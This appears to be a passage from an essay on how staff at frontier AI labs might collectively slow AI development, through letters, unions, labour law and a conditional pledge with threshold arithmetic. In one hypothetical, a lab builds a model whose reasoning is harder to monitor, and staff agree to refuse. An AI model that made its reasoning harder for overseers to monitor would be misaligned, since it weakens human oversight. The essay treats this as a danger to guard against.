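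The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 had 1,224 signatures from staff at frontier AI companies when thezvi discussed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position, in which none could risk slowing down alone, to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what seems safest for itself and all end up worse off.

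Letters that made more immediate demands had little success that year. In February, staff at Google and OpenAI asked for limits on military uses of AI. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted just over 200 signatures at first, and Lovely reports that the total later passed 1,000. In the spring, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified work. Both companies still agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI in classified work for "any lawful use". Mohamed Abdalla, of the University of Alberta, writes that successes such as the cancellation of Project Dragonfly, Google's planned censored search engine for China, have become less frequent. He says this is partly because companies retaliate more and sign contracts that they cannot cancel under pressure from staff.

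In May, some of Google DeepMind's British staff asked the company to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Middle East Eye reports that 98% had voted in favour, but the vote was only among CWU members at the company. One of the staff's demands was "the individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds", according to Morningstar's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*. Google rejected the request but offered talks, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. CWU expected the talks to lead to a formal ballot within months, according to its article *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*.

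A right like this would protect Ingrid from a reprimand, but her manager could still ask a colleague to start the run. It would make refusing less risky for staff, but no more effective unless many of them used the right at once.

The DeepMind organisers also considered "research strikes". Lovely quotes a report that staff would stop doing work that was likely to significantly improve products such as Gemini, but keep making minor updates so that nobody noticed. This might slow the company down. But managers who don't know about a strike have no reason to give in to it, and the strikers would have to deceive them.

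In the United States, only 1.3% of workers in professional and technical services belong to a union, according to Andrias in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*. A looser group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, announced itself the week Jacob Coxon resigned. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that the group aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, urged those who stayed to ask how to use their "leverage in staying".

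Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made a longer case for such groups in November. Most employers can eventually replace strikers, but few people can do a top AI researcher's job, so he thinks a company would want to negotiate with a dozen of them whatever the law required. An organisation could hold the company to the company's September promises, such as admitting outside evaluators by a fixed date, and demand to know how the company divides its computing power. Alexander thinks even staff who trust their executives should organise, because outsiders have more reason to believe a promise if people inside will protest when the company breaks it.

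### What does US labour law protect?

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection". They don't need a union, and two people can be enough. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that a company in Baltimore had broken this law by firing seven non-union machinists for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop.

Ingrid and Tomas could therefore jointly demand better protection for whistleblowers or more staff for the safety team, since both affect working conditions. Alexander thinks recursive self-improvement would count too, because it threatens researchers' own jobs. But if their only complaint is that the model endangers the public, the company could probably fire them for striking. Alexander does not expect them to win by arguing that a catastrophe would ruin working conditions too, because it would damage everything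 else at least as much.

Legal protection can depend on how staff protest as well as what they protest about. US labour law generally does not protect partial strikes, in which employees stay at work but refuse to do part of it. If Ingrid's team came in on Friday and did everything except start the run, they could lose protection they might have had if they had all walked out.

Even protected strikers may lose their jobs. Under *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), an employer may permanently replace people who strike over ordinary working conditions, though the strikers have priority when suitable jobs open up. People who strike against an employer's breach of labour law can normally get their jobs back. *What if AI safety employees unionised* adds that the Act does not protect supervisors. A reader replied that leading a team does not in itself make someone a supervisor, since the test is whether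 they have powers such as hiring, disciplining or directing others with independent judgement.

If most of the staff chose a union, the company would have to bargain with it over pay, hours and working conditions, but not over its general business strategy. The union could still reduce what staff lose by refusing unsafe work, for example by negotiating for shares to keep vesting during a strike.

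Staff at different companies might also make agreements that their employers cannot. The Irish Times reports that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to slow down. Alexander imagines OpenAI ordering its researchers to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, because Anthropic might build one first. Staff at both companies could promise one another to refuse. He admits this might be legally borderline. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court protected unions that act in their own interest and do not combine with non-labour groups, so the staff would have a weak legal case if their chief executives had secretly arranged the deal.

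### Forty researchers and a threshold

In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a conditional pledge. Researchers would promise to stop making models more powerful for a set number of months, but only if enough people at every frontier AI company made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out or work only on safety.

Suppose 50 people at Ingrid's company have the skills to work on the new model, and the company needs 35 of them to keep to its schedule. If only Ingrid stops, 49 remain and the work goes on. The company would still have enough people if 15 stopped, so the schedule slips only when a sixteenth does.

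Now suppose 40 of the 50 each promise to stop if at least 15 others do. Ingrid no longer has to fear that a colleague will take over her work, because most of those who could have made the same promise. She also won't give up her job for a protest too small to have any effect. And one researcher's misjudgement can't halt the work, because so many people must agree.

The promise needs a clear starting signal. If each of the 40 waits to see 15 others stop, nobody will go first. They could instead give their signatures to a lawyer or nonprofit, which would keep the names secret and, once enough people had signed, announce a date for everyone to stop.

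| Number who sign | What happens | Cost to those who sign | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Nobody has to stop | Small, unless the company learns their names | Work continues on schedule |
| 16 | All stop, but if one backs out the rest are released | Each risks pay, shares and perhaps a visa | 34 people remain, so the schedule slips |
| 40 | All stop, and the promise survives even if 24 back out | The same risks, but dismissing everyone would hurt the company more | 10 people remain, so most work stops |

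Suppose Ingrid, with her $3 million in unvested shares, has an 80% chance of dismissal if she refuses alone. Her expected loss is $2.4 million. If refusing with 39 others reduces that chance to 10%, her expected loss falls to $300,000. These figures are invented, and a colleague with a visa to lose or savings to live on would face a different risk.

If the threshold isn't met, 12 people who think the work is reckless carry on with it, and the public bears the risk. This makes a conditional promise unsuitable for some acts. If it is wrong to start Friday's run without the two checks, Ingrid should refuse whether or not 15 others do. The promise is better suited to withdrawing from a project, which might achieve little unless many people did it together.

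### How the promise could fail

Too few people may sign. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* argues that even this would be useful, because it would show governments that they cannot rely on researchers to restrain the industry. But if only 12 of the 50 signed, the company could claim that the other 38 were content, even though some might have been afraid to sign.

People may also sign and then back out. Suppose each signatory has a 60% chance of keeping the promise, independently of the others. If 40 sign, the chance that at least 16 stop is over 99%. If only 20 sign, the chance is about 5%. In reality people would watch one another, so a few early defections could cause many more.

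An employer that thinks the signatories are bluffing might offer some of them money to stay. It would have to persuade only one if exactly 16 have signed, but 25 if 40 have signed, which would cost $50 million at $2 million each. It could also fire a few suspected organisers before the list is long enough. If the promise takes effect only when the company crosses a particular line, *What if AI safety employees unionised* predicts that a company that ignores safety will look for ways to carry on without technically crossing it.

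Competitors may keep going, so the May proposal requires enough signatures at each of seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, before the pledge takes effect. A shortage at any one of them would block it, and Chinese researchers may face greater scrutiny from their government. Leaving some companies out would make the threshold easier to reach but would let those companies catch up. In the discussion of *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, one reader estimated that companies they considered untrustworthy were only two to five months behind the leader. On that estimate, a year's pause would need those companies' staff to join, though a one-week delay to finish two safety checks would not.

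The promise may also weaken over time. If AI systems did so much of the research that Ingrid's company needed only 10 of its 50 specialists, the company could keep to its schedule even if all 40 signatories stopped. Lovely and Alexander urge staff to use their leverage before this happens.

### Does staying need a limit set in advance?

Tomas can stay only by making compromises he dislikes. Suppose each compromise does 1 unit of harm, and he thinks the influence he keeps by staying will do 5 units of good. He accepts the first compromise, and then a second for the same reason. After six, he has accepted 6 units of harm, which is more than the good he expects, but the next compromise still looks worthwhile because he weighs only 1 more unit of harm against the 5 units of good.

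He is right to ignore past harm if his influence is worth 5. But if he compromised six times and won no concessions, that would be evidence that it is worth much less. He may also keep saving his influence for a later dispute, as the American officials who kept quiet about Vietnam did.

*Why I left Google DeepMind*, by a former researcher there, shows how hard it can be to judge from outside whether staff do more by staying. The researcher persuaded Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to publicly support Anthropic in its legal dispute with the Pentagon, and also asked him to use his leverage to stop Google's own military deal. The researcher does not think Dean did so. If Dean did object in private, it would be hard for outsiders to know.

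Lovely raises a similar doubt about Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. DeepMind once insisted that the military would never use its technology, but Google has since dropped its ban on AI for weapons. Hassabis denied that this was a compromise that let him keep pursuing human-level AI, and pointed to greater geopolitical uncertainty. Lovely thinks Hassabis may have sincerely changed his mind, or may have given up a principle "to stay in the room where it happens".

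A limit written down beforehand would help someone like Tomas tell a change of mind from a series of excuses. *What if AI safety employees unionised* describes a researcher who tells her boss that she will quit if the company starts racing towards human-level AI. The company does, and she stays. If she threatens to quit again, her boss has less reason to believe her. She therefore needs a limit that she will act on the first time. Nobody will believe she would give up millions of dollars over a limit that is too trivial, and the company may cross one that is too extreme only when it is too late to prevent the harm.

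Carlsmith did not want to rule out learning something at Anthropic that would bring his views closer to his colleagues'. That is reasonable because a limit that an outsider sets may rest on a misunderstanding. Tomas could therefore treat some limits as final and others as a reason to review his decision. He might resolve never to record an unfinished check as complete, even if doing so would preserve his influence. If the company again started training before he had finished his checks, he could agree to leave unless he convinced two colleagues, chosen in advance and with no shares at stake, that his presence had changed something since the last time.
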